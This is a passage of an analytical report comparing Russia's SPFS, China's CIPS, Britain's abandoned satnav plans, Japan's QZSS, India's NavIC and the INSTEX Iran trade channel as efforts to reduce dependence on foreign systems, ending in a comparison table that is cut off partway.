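The number of organisations on SPFS rose from 557 in January 2024 to 584 at the end of that year. It then fell to 579 at the end of 2025 and 573 in mid-2026. SWIFT connects more than 11,000 organisations.

Most SPFS users are Russian. Nabiullina said in April 2024 that just over 160 were from abroad, spread across 20 countries. That leaves roughly 400 Russian users, so the total is a poor measure of the system's foreign reach. By April 2025 the number of countries had risen to 24, according to Re: Russia, an analytical site critical of the Kremlin. The central bank has not said how many of the departures since then were foreign, and outsiders can't check because it removed the list of participants from its website in April 2022.

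It had good reason to hide the list, since a foreign bank that uses SPFS risks Western sanctions. In June 2024 the EU banned EU banks operating outside Russia from using the system. In November the US Treasury threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions, warning that it might treat joining SPFS as a "red flag" and was prepared to act more aggressively against banks that joined.

The EU now penalises foreign users too. In April 2026 it imposed transaction bans on four financial institutions outside Russia, either for helping to evade sanctions or for connecting to SPFS. In July it imposed the same ban on a bank in Kyrgyzstan linked to SPFS.

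A foreign bank therefore has to weigh easier payments to Russia against the possible loss of its euro and dollar business, which for most banks is worth far more. Hiding the names of member banks reduces this risk but also makes the network less attractive, because a bank can't easily tell whom it could reach by joining. The central bank also stopped publishing its register of foreign payment service providers in 2024, and Interfax's *Central Bank of Russia extends suspension of publication of data* (2025) reports that the register will stay hidden until the end of 2026. The number of these providers fell from 24 at the start of 2022 to four a year later, then recovered to 15 by the start of 2025.

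Sanctions on users can explain only part of why so few foreign institutions joined SPFS. The network was almost ten years old when the EU banned its use, and it still had only about 160 foreign participants. Foreign banks that could reach their Russian partners through SWIFT gained little from a second network. After 2022, the partners that most needed SPFS were the sanctioned Russian banks, which were also the riskiest to deal with.

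Iran is the exception. Russia has linked SPFS to SEPAM, Iran's interbank messaging system, and in early 2025 the head of Iran's central bank said the two were practically unified. An opinion column in the business newspaper Vedomosti, *Protected transit* (2026), says that banks in the two countries can now deal with each other without Western clearing centres. Many Iranian banks were already under sanctions, so they had less to lose than banks elsewhere. Re: Russia describes this link, and the one between Mir and the Iranian card system Shetab, as more important for Iran than for Russia.

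Russia is still looking for other partners. On 22 October 2026 the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said Russia was working with countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America to connect their messaging systems, according to Interfax's *Russia is working on integrating systems for transmitting financial information*. Six days later Putin urged African states to adopt SPFS, saying it would protect payments from political interference by "unfriendly" countries. Interfax's *Russia calls on Africa to move to alternative mechanisms for transmitting financial information* (2026) reports the speech and adds that no foreign bank has yet opened a branch in Russia, although a law has allowed this since September 2025. Russia needs such branches, or more correspondent accounts, before any new messaging link can support much trade.

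Putin's argument to African governments is the same one that persuaded Russia to build SPFS. But an African bank that joined would depend on a network owned by Russia's central bank and would risk losing access to the Western system it already uses. The Vedomosti column, which supports closer cooperation with friendly states, concedes that a purely sovereign system for international payments would be impractical because they always need participants in other countries.

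### How Russian trade gets paid for

Russia's foreign trade has continued despite the limits of SPFS. Re: Russia puts this trade at more than $700 billion and describes the payment arrangements that support it as relatively successful. Companies improvised many of these arrangements in 2022, and the government started to organise them in 2024.

The largest change is in the currencies Russia uses for trade. The yuan's share of payments for Russian exports rose from less than 1% to 16% during 2022. By 2025, about 55% of payments for Russia's foreign trade were in roubles and 30% were in currencies of other countries that had not joined the sanctions, mainly the yuan. Western currencies, chiefly the dollar and the euro, made up 15% or less. A payment in yuan can avoid American and European banks, so it addresses the settlement problem that SPFS does not solve.

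Re: Russia attributes the rouble's large share mainly to netting, in which companies set what Russians owe abroad against what foreigners owe Russians. Much less money then has to cross the border, and the Russian companies settle among themselves in roubles, so the large share does not mean that foreigners want to hold roubles. Other trade goes through intermediaries in countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. Some companies pay in cryptocurrency, which Russia has allowed for foreign trade under an experimental scheme since September 2024. Barter remains rare.

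Accounts of the cost differ. The head of Russia's financial monitoring agency told Putin that netting takes only a few days and costs about as much as an ordinary SWIFT transfer. Re: Russia accepts that netting works well but considers the whole arrangement increasingly expensive, because long chains of intermediaries charge fees and sometimes fail. These payments also do not restore Russia's access to foreign loans and investment. The government raised almost $3 billion when it first sold bonds in yuan in December 2025, but most of the buyers were Russian banks and exporters.

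Officials make much bolder claims about newer systems. In October 2026 Finance Minister Anton Siluanov promoted A7, a Russian payment company that was preparing to offer transfers in Africa for a 0.3% fee. "Nobody can cut you off," Putin said, according to *Russia Showcases Payment Systems Operating Beyond Western Control* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

The Financial Times had published evidence against this a month earlier. Its investigation, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Babel in *FT*, found that A7 had moved more than $6.9 billion through international banks, using foreign companies with access to SWIFT. One of A7's founders is Promsvyazbank, which SWIFT disconnected in March 2022. At least part of this supposedly independent system therefore still relied on the network it was meant to replace, and the banks involved could refuse further payments once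 they knew who was behind them.

Russia has also become more dependent on China. China buys much of Russia's energy, supplies much of its machinery and handles many of its payments. By mid-2023 about 30 Russian banks had joined CIPS, China's payment system, but only through Chinese banks that were direct members. Large Chinese state banks generally avoid Russian business, and smaller ones demand high fees or complicated guarantees. According to Re: Russia, this dependence is far greater than Russia's earlier reliance on the Western financial system. If Beijing tightened its rules on Russian payments, Russian banks could still use SPFS to message one another, but it could not replace their accounts at Chinese banks.

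## CIPS: China's system for payments in its own currency

The Cross-border Interbank Payment System (CIPS) handles international payments in China's currency, the renminbi, whose unit is the yuan. China launched it in October 2015, a year after Russia created SPFS. Unlike SPFS, which only carries messages, CIPS also settles payments. The two systems were also responses to different threats. China's banks as a whole have never lost access to SWIFT, and China designed CIPS to work with it.

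### How CIPS works

The closest Western equivalent of CIPS is CHIPS, a New York network on which large banks settle dollar payments. SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reports that China's central bank modeled CIPS on CHIPS. Lawfare also describes CHIPS as a better comparison than SWIFT.

Before CIPS, a foreign bank could send yuan to China through an offshore bank that the People's Bank had appointed to clear the currency or through a correspondent bank in mainland China, according to Gomi (2015), a researcher at Japan's Institute for International Monetary Affairs. CIPS added a common platform and left both older routes open. On launch day, ICBC's *Clearing Bank Notice No. 25* (2015) described CIPS to banks in Singapore as an "alternative channel" that would run alongside the domestic payment system.

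Direct participants have their own accounts in CIPS and can send and receive its messages. Indirect participants have no account and make payments through a direct participant. In its first phase, CIPS settled each payment individually and in full, according to NAFMII (2015), a Chinese financial industry association.

One of the first payments went from IKEA's Chinese business to Luxembourg. Standard Chartered (2015) cleared it through its Chinese subsidiary, a direct participant. Most foreign banks have no such account, so their payments take an extra step. Suppose that an importer in Nairobi owes a factory in Guangzhou 350,000 yuan, and that the importer's bank is an indirect participant. Leaving fees aside, the payment might go as follows:

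1. The Nairobi bank deducts the equivalent in shillings from the importer's account. If it has no yuan, it buys some.
2. It sends a SWIFT message to a bank in Shanghai where it keeps a yuan account, asking it to pay the factory.
3. The Shanghai bank, a direct participant, deducts 350,000 yuan from the Nairobi bank's account and sends an instruction through CIPS.
4. CIPS debits the Shanghai bank's account in the system and credits that of the factory's bank, which is also a direct participant. This settles the payment between the two banks.
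5. The factory's bank credits the factory.

The payment still used SWIFT in step 2. Most banks outside China reach CIPS this way, according to *Testimony of Martin Chorzempa before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026). Losing SWIFT would therefore disrupt their payments in yuan as well as in dollars. A direct participant can use CIPS's own messages instead of SWIFT. Standard Bank of Johannesburg gained this option when it became one in 2025, according to NTU's *Yuan payments system makes inroads in Africa*.

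No American bank takes part in steps 2 to 5, so the United States can't block them as it can a dollar payment. Step 1 is more exposed because banks usually buy yuan with dollars, so the Nairobi bank would probably exchange its shillings for dollars first.

### Why China built it

On 30 March 2012, a newspaper owned by the People's Bank reported that the bank had decided to build CIPS. SWIFT had cut off Iranian banks only 13 days earlier, but *New RMB system in the works* (Wang, 2012) reports that the decision followed feasibility studies with commercial banks, which had probably begun before the cutoff. A senior central bank official told Wang that staff had to process many cross-border payments by hand, which made the existing arrangements inefficient and less secure. The official also said that the new system would be compatible with SWIFT.

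China also had a commercial reason to build CIPS. It had been promoting the renminbi abroad since 2009, and by the end of 2011 companies had used the currency for 2.58 trillion yuan of trade with China. Transactions in renminbi still cost much more than those in dollars. In a white paper with data up to August 2012, SWIFT itself argued that renminbi clearing would eventually need longer operating hours to cover more time zones, and should tie up less of the banks' money.

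The People's Bank hoped to finish CIPS within two years, but it took more than three. Meanwhile, European politicians discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT. If this had changed China's purpose, the central bank's publications in 2015 might show it. In March a deputy governor, Yi Gang, announced that CIPS would start that year, and China Daily (2015) reported that it would cut costs and processing times and so encourage use of the currency. In June the People's Bank of China's *Renminbi Internationalisation Report* (2015) put better infrastructure for the currency first in its outlook. *New system to promote yuan in global trade* (Xie, 2015) reports that at the launch in October another deputy governor, Fan Yifei, again emphasised lower costs and faster processing.

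These documents don't prove that China had no fear of sanctions, because central banks have little reason to publicize such a fear. The design of CIPS is better evidence that losing SWIFT was not China's main concern. A government that mainly feared losing SWIFT would have started with a separate messaging network, as Russia did, but China started with settlement and let most foreign banks keep using SWIFT to reach CIPS.

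Chorzempa gives more weight to sanctions, arguing that disconnecting Iranian and Russian banks gave countries such as China an incentive to create backups. There is good evidence for this in recent years. In 2025 the central bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, warned that governments tend to use a dominant currency as a weapon. *Beijing Learning Lessons From Russian Response to Financial War* (Cheung, 2025) describes speeding up CIPS's development as one precaution China took after studying Russia's experience. Sinification's *Financial Security* reports that the Chinese economist Lian Ping has recommended expanding CIPS to protect China against American sanctions.

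Fear of sanctions therefore better explains why China kept expanding CIPS after 2022 than why it started the system. Similarly, the 1996 missile crisis better explains why China continued developing BeiDou than why it began.

### How far it has grown

CIPS opened with 19 direct and 176 indirect participants. By the end of 2025 it had 193 direct and 1,573 indirect participants in 124 countries and regions, according to Zhou (2026) in *MNCs drive expansion of China's CIPS*. At the end of August 2026 it had 211 direct and 1,642 indirect participants, according to the Greek business site Newmoney (2026). The operator claims to serve almost 5,300 banks in 192 countries and regions, which must include many that have not joined. SWIFT is still several times larger.

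CIPS has participants in many countries, but in May 2025 most direct participants were Chinese banks, their foreign branches, or the Chinese branches of international banks such as HSBC, JPMorgan and Citibank. According to FXC Intelligence (2026), a payments research company, 35% of indirect participants were in mainland China in early 2026, down from 43% in 2020. Another 38% were elsewhere in Asia and 17% were in Europe.

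| Period | Value of payments through CIPS (trillion yuan) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 175 | +43% |
| 2025 | 180.2 | +3% |
| January to October 2026 | 182.8 | |

Bloomberg calculated the 2026 figure. Ifeng's *CIPS transactions hit a record 182.8 trillion yuan in ten months* (2026), a Chinese report, puts it at $27.4 trillion. If payments continue at the same rate, the total for 2026 will be about 219 trillion yuan, over a fifth more than in 2025.

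These totals are a poor measure of trade because they count every payment, including those for shares, bonds and currency, and investors may move the same money many times a year. The average CIPS payment in March 2026 was worth about 26 million yuan, or $3.7 million. Ifeng also cites a Goldman Sachs report that puts bond investment at 46% of cross-border renminbi transactions, more than any other use.

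### The Iran war and the record of 2026

CIPS traffic rose sharply in March 2026, after the United States attacked Iran and fighting disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

| Month in 2026 | Average daily value (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| February | About 620 |
| March | 920.5 |
| April | About 775 |
| May | 673.9 |
| June | 827.9 |

The March average was a record, but only 20% higher than a year earlier. CIPS also set a single-day record of 1.22 trillion yuan. FXC Intelligence dates the single-day record to April, while other accounts date it to March.

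The war gave some traders a direct reason to use yuan. Iran reportedly demanded tolls in yuan or cryptocurrency from ships passing through the strait, and it considered letting crude oil through only if the buyer paid in yuan. Ding Shuang, Standard Chartered's chief economist for Greater China, also pointed to the yuan's stability during the crisis and the growing number of banks on CIPS.

There is less evidence that the war changed how other countries pay for oil. Greene (2026), in *The Hormuz Conflict and the Limits of Renminbi Internationalization*, found no sign that exporters in Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, the region's main users of renminbi, had accepted much of it for oil. Trade made up only 18% of renminbi payments between China and the Middle East in 2024, and most of the rest seems to have been investment. Hong Kong's renminbi payment system handled over three times as much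 as CIPS in 2025, but its volume from March to June 2026 was 7% lower than a year earlier and 24% lower than two years earlier.

Greene attributes part of the March increase on CIPS to financial trading, because dollar and euro payments through Hong Kong also jumped, by 31% and 26%. But the Hong Kong figures are monthly totals, so part of their rise probably reflects February being short and including the Lunar New Year holiday. The CIPS figures are daily averages, so the two increases are not directly comparable.

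In July, Greene saw no sign yet of a lasting change in the use of the renminbi, but later figures suggest that CIPS, at least, has kept growing. Even if January was as busy as March, banks sent only about 96 trillion of the 182.8 trillion yuan in the first half of the year. They must then have sent about 87 trillion through CIPS between July and October, or more than a trillion yuan per working day. So the busiest months of 2026 came well after the first shock of the war, and trade with Iran can hardly explain them.

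China also revised the CIPS rules, with effect from 1 February 2026. The system can now support exchanges of yuan for foreign currency in which both sides settle at the same time, so neither bank risks paying without being paid. A foreign direct participant can also choose any qualified direct participant as its custodian, which no longer has to be a bank in mainland China. Ju Jiandong, a professor at Tsinghua University, expects this to make joining much easier. According to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government site, the People's Bank explained the revision by saying that the old rules no longer suited so many participants.

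The new rules have not obviously brought in banks faster. CIPS gained 17 direct participants between the end of March and the end of August 2026, compared with 19 in the last seven months of 2025. Other measures may have mattered more. In late February the central bank encouraged Chinese banks to lend yuan to banks abroad, according to Xinhua's *China's central bank to support cross-border RMB interbank financing business* (2026). Dariusz Kowalczyk of the Spanish bank BBVA attributes the record year to China's continued promotion of CIPS and to growing trade and investment. According to a Vietnamese report, Báo Mới's *Yuan transactions through China's cross-border payment system may set a record this year*, he thinks growth in 2025 was slow partly because it is measured against an exceptional 2024, and that CIPS may also have already signed up most of the users that were easy to win.

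### How much traffic bypasses SWIFT

In 2022 about 80% of CIPS payments came with a SWIFT message, according to Steil's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure since, so estimates of how that share has changed rely on indirect evidence.

The renminbi's share of payments on SWIFT peaked at 4.7% in July 2024 and fell to 2.95% by October 2026, according to Etnet (2026), a Hong Kong financial news service. Over the same period, CIPS traffic grew and dozens of banks became direct participants, which can use CIPS messages instead of SWIFT's. Steil concludes that large volumes of messages have moved from SWIFT to CIPS. This is probably right, but the fall in the SWIFT share doesn't show how many messages moved. The share also falls when payments in other currencies grow, and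 a new direct participant may keep using SWIFT for some payments.

In his speech to the Financial Street Forum, Pan (2026) put the renminbi's share of international payments at 3–4% in SWIFT's statistics, but at 6–7% once CIPS and transfers within banks' own systems are included. If both figures are right, SWIFT's statistics miss about half of the renminbi's use in payments. The difference doesn't measure how much CIPS has taken from SWIFT, because it includes transfers within banks that may never have used SWIFT. Pan also has an interest in making his country's currency look widely used. FXC Intelligence still describes CIPS as relying on SWIFT for a large proportion of its messages.

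The US government could lose information as well as the power to disconnect banks. CSIS's *Sanctions, SWIFT, and China's Cross-Border Interbank Payments System* explains that the government uses SWIFT data to check whether third parties comply with its sanctions. The government gets no such data on payments that use only CIPS messages.

SWIFT has treated CIPS as a partner. It announced a collaboration with CIPS some years ago (GlobalCapital, *Swift announces RMB data, Cips collaboration*). In July 2026 Kevin Wong, SWIFT's chief executive for Asia-Pacific, said that the two systems complemented each other and that SWIFT did not want to compete with regional payment systems (Su, *SWIFT Can Complement China's Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, APAC CEO Says*). Both sides benefit, because SWIFT carries messages for payments that settle on CIPS, and Chinese banks can reach thousands of institutions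 that have never joined CIPS. The People's Bank has called SWIFT a "global public good". China can keep this access while it expands CIPS, so it does not have to choose between them.

### What limits CIPS

The main obstacle to wider use of CIPS is the currency. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, so a foreign exporter with a large balance in yuan has few good places to invest it. In mid-2025 foreigners held about $33.7 trillion of American shares and long-term debt, but only about $1 trillion of shares and bonds in mainland China. Zhou Xiaochuan, a former governor of the People's Bank, has observed that foreign companies tend to buy yuan shortly before they have to pay and avoid holding it for long. Chorzempa thinks significantly loosening these controls would do more for the yuan than anything else China could do. China's leaders have repeatedly put financial stability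 first because they fear money would leave in a crisis.

The renminbi also depends on the dollar. In 2025 the dollar was on the other side of 96% of institutional trades in renminbi, up from 94% in 2022. A company that accepts renminbi usually wants to be able to exchange them for dollars, and those dollars pass through banks that the United States can reach. Iran has strong reasons to avoid the dollar and sells most of its oil to China for renminbi, but Greene cites reports that it has given up as much as 30 to 50% of the oil's market price to turn the proceeds into dollars and euros.

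China has tried to make yuan easier to obtain through swap lines, agreements under which it lends yuan to foreign central banks in exchange for their currencies. At the end of June 2026 it had 32 such agreements worth about 4.5 trillion yuan, but foreign central banks had drawn only 132.8 billion, or 3%, according to *Yuan Ranks Third in Global Payments Under Broader Measure, PBOC Chief Says* (Ding, 2026). Most of the countries that have used them were short of foreign currency or had trouble with their debts. China is also adding investments and ways to insure against exchange-rate changes, as *China's plan to make renminbi a global currency enters faster phase* (The Straits Times) describes, but it has opened its markets only gradually.

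Like SPFS, CIPS can't protect a bank that does business in dollars from American secondary sanctions. For this reason, payments for Iranian oil reportedly go through mid-sized Chinese banks with few connections to the dollar system, while large banks avoid them. According to Chorzempa, Chinese experts tend to recommend complying with American sanctions so that China does not become a target itself.

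A bank that joins CIPS to depend less on the United States will depend more on China, which could one day use access to its currency as leverage. Other governments may hesitate for this reason. Indian authorities reportedly discouraged payments in renminbi in 2023.

If SWIFT disconnected all of China's banks, direct participants in CIPS could still use it to pay each other in yuan. But foreign banks without CIPS accounts would have to find another way to send payment instructions, and about 70% of China's goods trade still uses other currencies, which CIPS was not built to replace. China is better prepared for a partial cut-off, in which only some of its banks lose access to SWIFT. Ding Shuang judges CIPS as a backup, and thinks its steady growth in participants is probably more important than the annual value of its payments, because that growth lets banks switch to CIPS quickly if they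 need to.

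## States that feared a cut-off and built less than a full replacement

Europe, Russia and China all worried about losing access to a foreign system and built their own. This does not prove that the worry was enough to make them build, because a list of existing systems leaves out states that had the same worry but did less.

Britain paid for studies of a global navigation system and then dropped the idea. Japan built satellites to supplement GPS rather than replace it. India built a regional system, but by 2026 too few of its satellites were working to give a position. A group of European governments opened a channel for trade with Iran, but it completed only one transaction.

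### Britain's cancelled system

Britain had put £1.2 billion into Galileo, and its armed forces were due to use the Public Regulated Service, the system's encrypted signal for governments. When Britain decided to leave the EU, the remaining members shut it out of discussions about how the signal would develop after 2019. The UK government objected that this reduced its confidence in the programme and discouraged British companies from taking part.

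At the end of November 2018, Prime Minister Theresa May announced that Britain would stop seeking access to Galileo's encrypted signal and develop its own alternative to the system, according to DW's *Post-Brexit UK won't use EU's Galileo satellites* (2018). Britain worried more that it could not fully trust the signal than that the EU would switch it off. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Ministry of Defence had concluded that British forces should not use encrypted signals that Britain had not been fully involved in developing, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018).

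Europe had given a similar reason for not relying on GPS. But the British government also said it would keep working with the United States on access to military GPS signals, which Washington controls. It was therefore willing to depend on the United States for a service it would not accept from other allies on similar terms. British civilians could still use the open signals of both GPS and Galileo, so Britain had lost only the European encrypted service.

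Independent experts put the cost of a British system at £3 billion to £5 billion, according to Forces News' *Britain Looks To Its Own GPS After EU Blocks Access To Galileo*. The government first allocated £92 million to an 18-month programme to draw up outline plans. In a written answer to parliament in July 2020, the minister Amanda Solloway said the programme had cost about £45.5 million by the end of March and had a budget of about £18.7 million for the next six months (StreetGuide, 2020). The two sums total £64.2 million, which matches the £64 million in The New World's *Government wasted £64 million on post-Brexit GPS scheme before it was abandoned*. Solloway later declined to give a breakdown, citing commercial and national security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems* (2020).

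The UK's satellite navigation programme ended on 30 September 2020 without building a satellite, but the government was still worried about dependence. Its announcement, *Government to explore new ways of delivering 'sat nav' for the UK* (2020), described the country as "entirely dependent on foreign systems" for satellite navigation. It also cited an estimate by the consultancy London Economics that a sustained disruption would cost the economy £1 billion a day.

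At that rate, a British system would have had to prevent three to five days of disruption to pay for itself, and it probably would not have. A political decision could deprive Britain of all satellite navigation only if several foreign governments acted together. Jamming or a solar storm could more easily disrupt GPS and Galileo at the same time, but either could disrupt a British system too. A third constellation of the same kind was therefore expensive insurance against an unlikely event. After a Cabinet Office study concluded that more work was needed, the government gave value for money as a reason to look at other options.

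A new programme replaced the old one in October 2020. It was set up to consider satellites in different orbits and whether allies could share the costs. The UK Space Agency's *Space Based PNT Programme* (positioning, navigation and timing) describes the aim as a "system of systems" in which no single failure would stop the whole service. Britain also invested in OneWeb, a satellite communications company. An agency official told eoPortal that navigation was not the reason for the investment, although the satellites might provide some extra resilience.

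Since then, most of the money has gone to equipment on the ground. The government published a policy framework in October 2023 that included plans for a National Timing Centre, according to Hansard (2023), the record of parliament. It also counted £16.8 million of existing research funding for quantum navigation towards the framework. In November 2025, as ISPreview (2025) reports, the government announced a further £155 million. Government Technology's *£155 million to protect critical services* gives the breakdown:

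| Project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Enhanced Loran, a navigation system that uses ground transmitters | £71 million |
| National Timing Centre | £68 million |
| Monitoring of interference with satellite signals | £13 million |
| Research on sending accurate time by satellite | £3 million |

The whole package costs between 3% and 5% of what experts had estimated for a constellation of British navigation satellites, which it does not include. It also protects against dangers that a British constellation would have shared with GPS, because Loran signals do not come from satellites and are hard to jam. Britain is also taking a small part in Celeste, a European Space Agency project to test ten navigation satellites in low orbit. The UK Space Agency has €4.4 million available for British participation.

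Britain therefore kept its dependence on foreign satellites for positioning, and spent its money on making their loss less damaging.

### Japan's additions to GPS

Japan designed its Quasi-Zenith Satellite System (QZSS) with the United States to complement GPS. Its satellites spend much of their time almost directly overhead, which improves reception in Japan's built-up cities. The first satellite was launched in 2010, and four were providing regular service by 2018. Their signals are compatible with GPS, so a suitable receiver can use them as additional GPS satellites.

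Indian Defense News' *NVS-03 In Orbit* (2026) describes QZSS as a system for improving navigation in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, not an independent worldwide service. Japan thus avoided the cost of a global constellation, and it kept full use of civilian GPS, which remained the basis of QZSS.

Europe had turned down a similar American offer in 1998 because it wanted a share of control. Europe and Japan were both US allies, so alliance alone can't explain why Japan accepted GPS as the foundation. Japan mainly wanted to fix poor reception, which it could do without controlling GPS.

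Japan is therefore weaker evidence than Britain of how states respond to fear of a cut-off, because there is little sign that such fear drove the original design of QZSS. Japan trusted Washington but still had some interest in independence. It later planned to expand QZSS to seven satellites, enough to provide positions in its region without GPS.

### What India was refused in 1999

India's regional system, NavIC (Navigation with Indian Constellation), has an origin story much like the one about China's missiles. In the spring and summer of 1999, India fought to drive Pakistani troops from mountain positions near Kargil, in Kashmir. According to the story, the United States refused India access to GPS during the fighting, and India decided to build its own system.

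Accounts differ on what the Americans refused. *Isro's NavIC down to 3 satellites* (Sharma, 2026) says that India asked for GPS data on the region and that Washington replied it would not help either side. According to ThePrint's *India's NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026), the United States denied GPS access that would have revealed the Pakistani army's locations. GPS could not have revealed them, because it does not track anyone on the ground.

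There is little documentary evidence of an American denial. Lele (2016), answering a reader's question for an Indian defence institute, wrote that open sources contained no official information about one, only a few references in the media.

There is good evidence, however, that the civilian signal kept working. *Airpower at 18,000'* (Lambeth, 2012), a study of the Indian Air Force in the war, draws on interviews with the force's leaders. Vinod Patney, who headed the air command responsible for the area, recalled that only one squadron had GPS when the fighting began. The air force then bought hand-held receivers on the open market and fitted them in its aircraft. Pilots flew towards a target's known coordinates and released their bombs at a set distance from it, which let them stay above the range of shoulder-fired missiles. Some MiG-21 pilots bombed at night with a GPS receiver and a stopwatch.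 The Pakistani air force's director of operations also described this GPS-assisted bombing, so the account does not depend only on Indian officers.

If the United States had jammed GPS over Kargil, the method would have failed. Washington may still have refused something else, such as maps, satellite images or the keys to the encrypted military signal. Refusing the keys would have mattered because the Americans were still degrading the civilian signal in 1999, and an error of up to 100 metres is a serious problem for a pilot aiming at a few tents on a mountain ridge. Refusal would also have been normal American policy, since few users outside the US and allied forces received keys. In the popular story, this possible refusal of the military signal has become a cut-off from the civilian one.

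The dates make it hard to say how much the war contributed to NavIC. The Indian Express' *India's navigation satellite system suffers major setback* (2026) says that the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) started work in 1999, after the war. Sharma dates government approval to May 2006, and Lele puts the start of development around 2010. These dates may refer to early studies, approval and construction. Counting from 1999, India took 14 years to launch its first satellite, in July 2013. The government approved the project six years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. As in Europe and Russia, better access to GPS did not persuade the government that it could do without its own system.

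### NavIC's failing clocks

India chose a regional system, NavIC, which covers its own territory and about 1,500 kilometres beyond. This required seven satellites, compared with 24 or more for a typical global constellation. NavIC offers an open signal for civilians and an encrypted one for authorised users, including the armed forces. The Indian Express puts its cost at nearly 22.5 billion rupees, or roughly $250 million, which is less than a tenth of what the European Commission estimated in 1999 that Galileo would cost.

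ISRO completed the constellation in April 2016, but the satellites' atomic clocks kept failing. A satellite without a working clock can still relay messages, but it can't time its signals accurately enough for navigation. By July 2025 India had launched 11 satellites. A minister told parliament that four provided positioning, four only broadcast messages, one had been decommissioned and two had not reached their intended orbits. One of those two, NVS-02, launched in January 2025, fell short because a valve controlling the flow of oxidiser to its engine failed, according to ETV Bharat's *India's Navigation Satellite System NavIC Goes Offline Amid Critical Satellite Loss* (2026).

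On 13 March 2026 the last working clock on another satellite, IRNSS-1F, stopped, three days after the satellite reached the end of its ten-year design life. It was the sixth satellite to lose its clocks. This left NavIC with three satellites for positioning, one fewer than it needs for an independent fix.

Most users still had satellite navigation, because their receivers also used foreign systems. In 2025 the government reported that 8,700 trains carried equipment combining NavIC with other constellations. The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India's national security and defence preparedness?* (2026) explains that the armed forces could also fall back on foreign signals. But they had lost the independent source for guided weapons that had justified NavIC, so India was relying on foreign governments for that purpose.

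ISRO launched a replacement satellite, NVS-03, on 30 October 2026. ISRO's chairman, V. Narayanan, said the launch had restored the minimum of four satellites, according to webindia123's *ISRO places NVS-03 satellite in orbit, restores NavIC to minimum operational configuration* (2026). His count included NVS-03, which had not yet entered service. On 3 November, *ISRO's NavIC Gets New Lease Of Life* (Jacob, 2026) still listed only three satellites as working. NVS-03 had reached its planned orbit by 4 November but needed tests and adjustments before it could offer full service, according to Metro Vaartha's Malayalam report *ഇന്ത്യയുടെ ദേശി ജിപിഎസ് 'നാവിക്' കാര്യക്ഷമമാകും; എൻവിഎസ്-03 ഭ്രമണപഥത്തിൽ*.

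Even with NVS-03 in service, NavIC will have no spare satellite. If one of the four satellites fails, or a hill blocks its signal, a user will again need a foreign system to get a position. NVS-03 carries an Indian-made atomic clock, which should reduce dependence on imported ones. It also broadcasts on a frequency that many phones already use. India plans at least two more satellites of the same generation.

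NavIC shows that a state can want independence without paying enough to maintain it. Indian politicians and newspapers have told the Kargil story for years, yet India did not launch working replacements fast enough to keep four satellites in service. The country could tolerate this neglect because GPS remained available, so trains and phones kept working when NavIC stopped.

### A European channel for trade with Iran

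In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, but European governments wanted to preserve the agreement. European companies still had access to SWIFT and the dollar, but they could lose American business if they traded with Iran, and SWIFT had again suspended Iranian banks. In response, France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, in January 2019.

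INSTEX was meant to work rather like barter, so that no bank would have to send a payment between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German company sells medicine to a hospital in Tehran, while a French company buys pistachios from an Iranian farm. The French company pays the German one, and the hospital pays the farm.

This only works if trade flows both ways. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* reports that in May 2019 the United States cancelled waivers that had allowed some purchases of Iranian oil, and European purchases ended. Europeans then owed Iran much less, which left much less money to pay European exporters.

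INSTEX hired its first substantial team later that year, after more governments had joined and put in capital. In March 2020 it completed its only transaction, the sale of about €500,000 of medication for blood conditions. Its ten government shareholders voted to dissolve the company on 9 March 2023.

INSTEX's shareholders blamed Iran for the channel's limited use, rather than fear of American sanctions among European firms and banks. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023), they reported "strong and sustained demand" from European exporters and accused Iran of blocking the channel for political reasons. The UK government (2023) said that Iran had deliberately refused further proposals, but also described the decision to close INSTEX as exclusively commercial.

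The shareholders had an interest in blaming Iran for INSTEX's failure, and their account is also consistent with sanctions having played a part. The demand came mainly from exporters of humanitarian goods, which American sanctions largely exempted, so it is little evidence of whether banks, carmakers or oil companies would have taken the risk. These firms had far more to lose in the United States than they could gain through INSTEX. Iran wanted to sell oil and may have seen little reason to support a channel that offered mostly medicine.

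INSTEX was cheap to create compared with a satellite constellation, and its owners included some of the world's richest governments, but it needed willing partners on both sides of every transaction. Its owners could not order private companies to trade with Iran, protect them from losing American customers or make Iran approve the deals. A government that launches a navigation satellite doesn't need anyone else's consent to use its signal.

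## What decides whether a dependent state builds its own system

The table below compares nine attempts to reduce dependence on foreign navigation or payment systems. Costs are not adjusted for inflation, and a dash means there is no reliable total.

| System | Trigger | Cut-off | Years from decision to service | Cost | Other benefits at home | Dependence left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | US refusal to share control of GPS, 1998 | Feared | 14 (2002–2016) | Over €19bn budgeted for 2007–2027, including EGNOS | Space contracts, receiver sales, guaranteed service | GPS for aircraft landings and many armed forces |
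| GLONASS (revival) | Failing satellites, recovering state revenue | Feared | 10 (2001–2011) | 140bn roubles | Receiver industry, crash alerts | Imported electronics |
| BeiDou | Gulf War, 1991 | Feared; the 1996 story is unproven | 9 to national service, 26 to global (1994–2020) | 60bn yuan planned by 2020 | Text messages, receiver industry | Little |
| SPFS | Threats over Crimea, 2014 | Feared in 2014, actual from 2022 | Under 1 | – | Control of domestic messaging | Accounts at foreign banks, especially Chinese ones |
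| CIPS | Slow, costly payments in yuan | Feared, mostly later | 3 (2012–2015) | – | Cheaper payments, wider use of the yuan | SWIFT messages, trade in dollars |
| NavIC | Kargil war, 1999 | Unproven | 10 (2006–2016) | 22.5bn rupees | Train tracking | GPS, when fewer than four satellites work |
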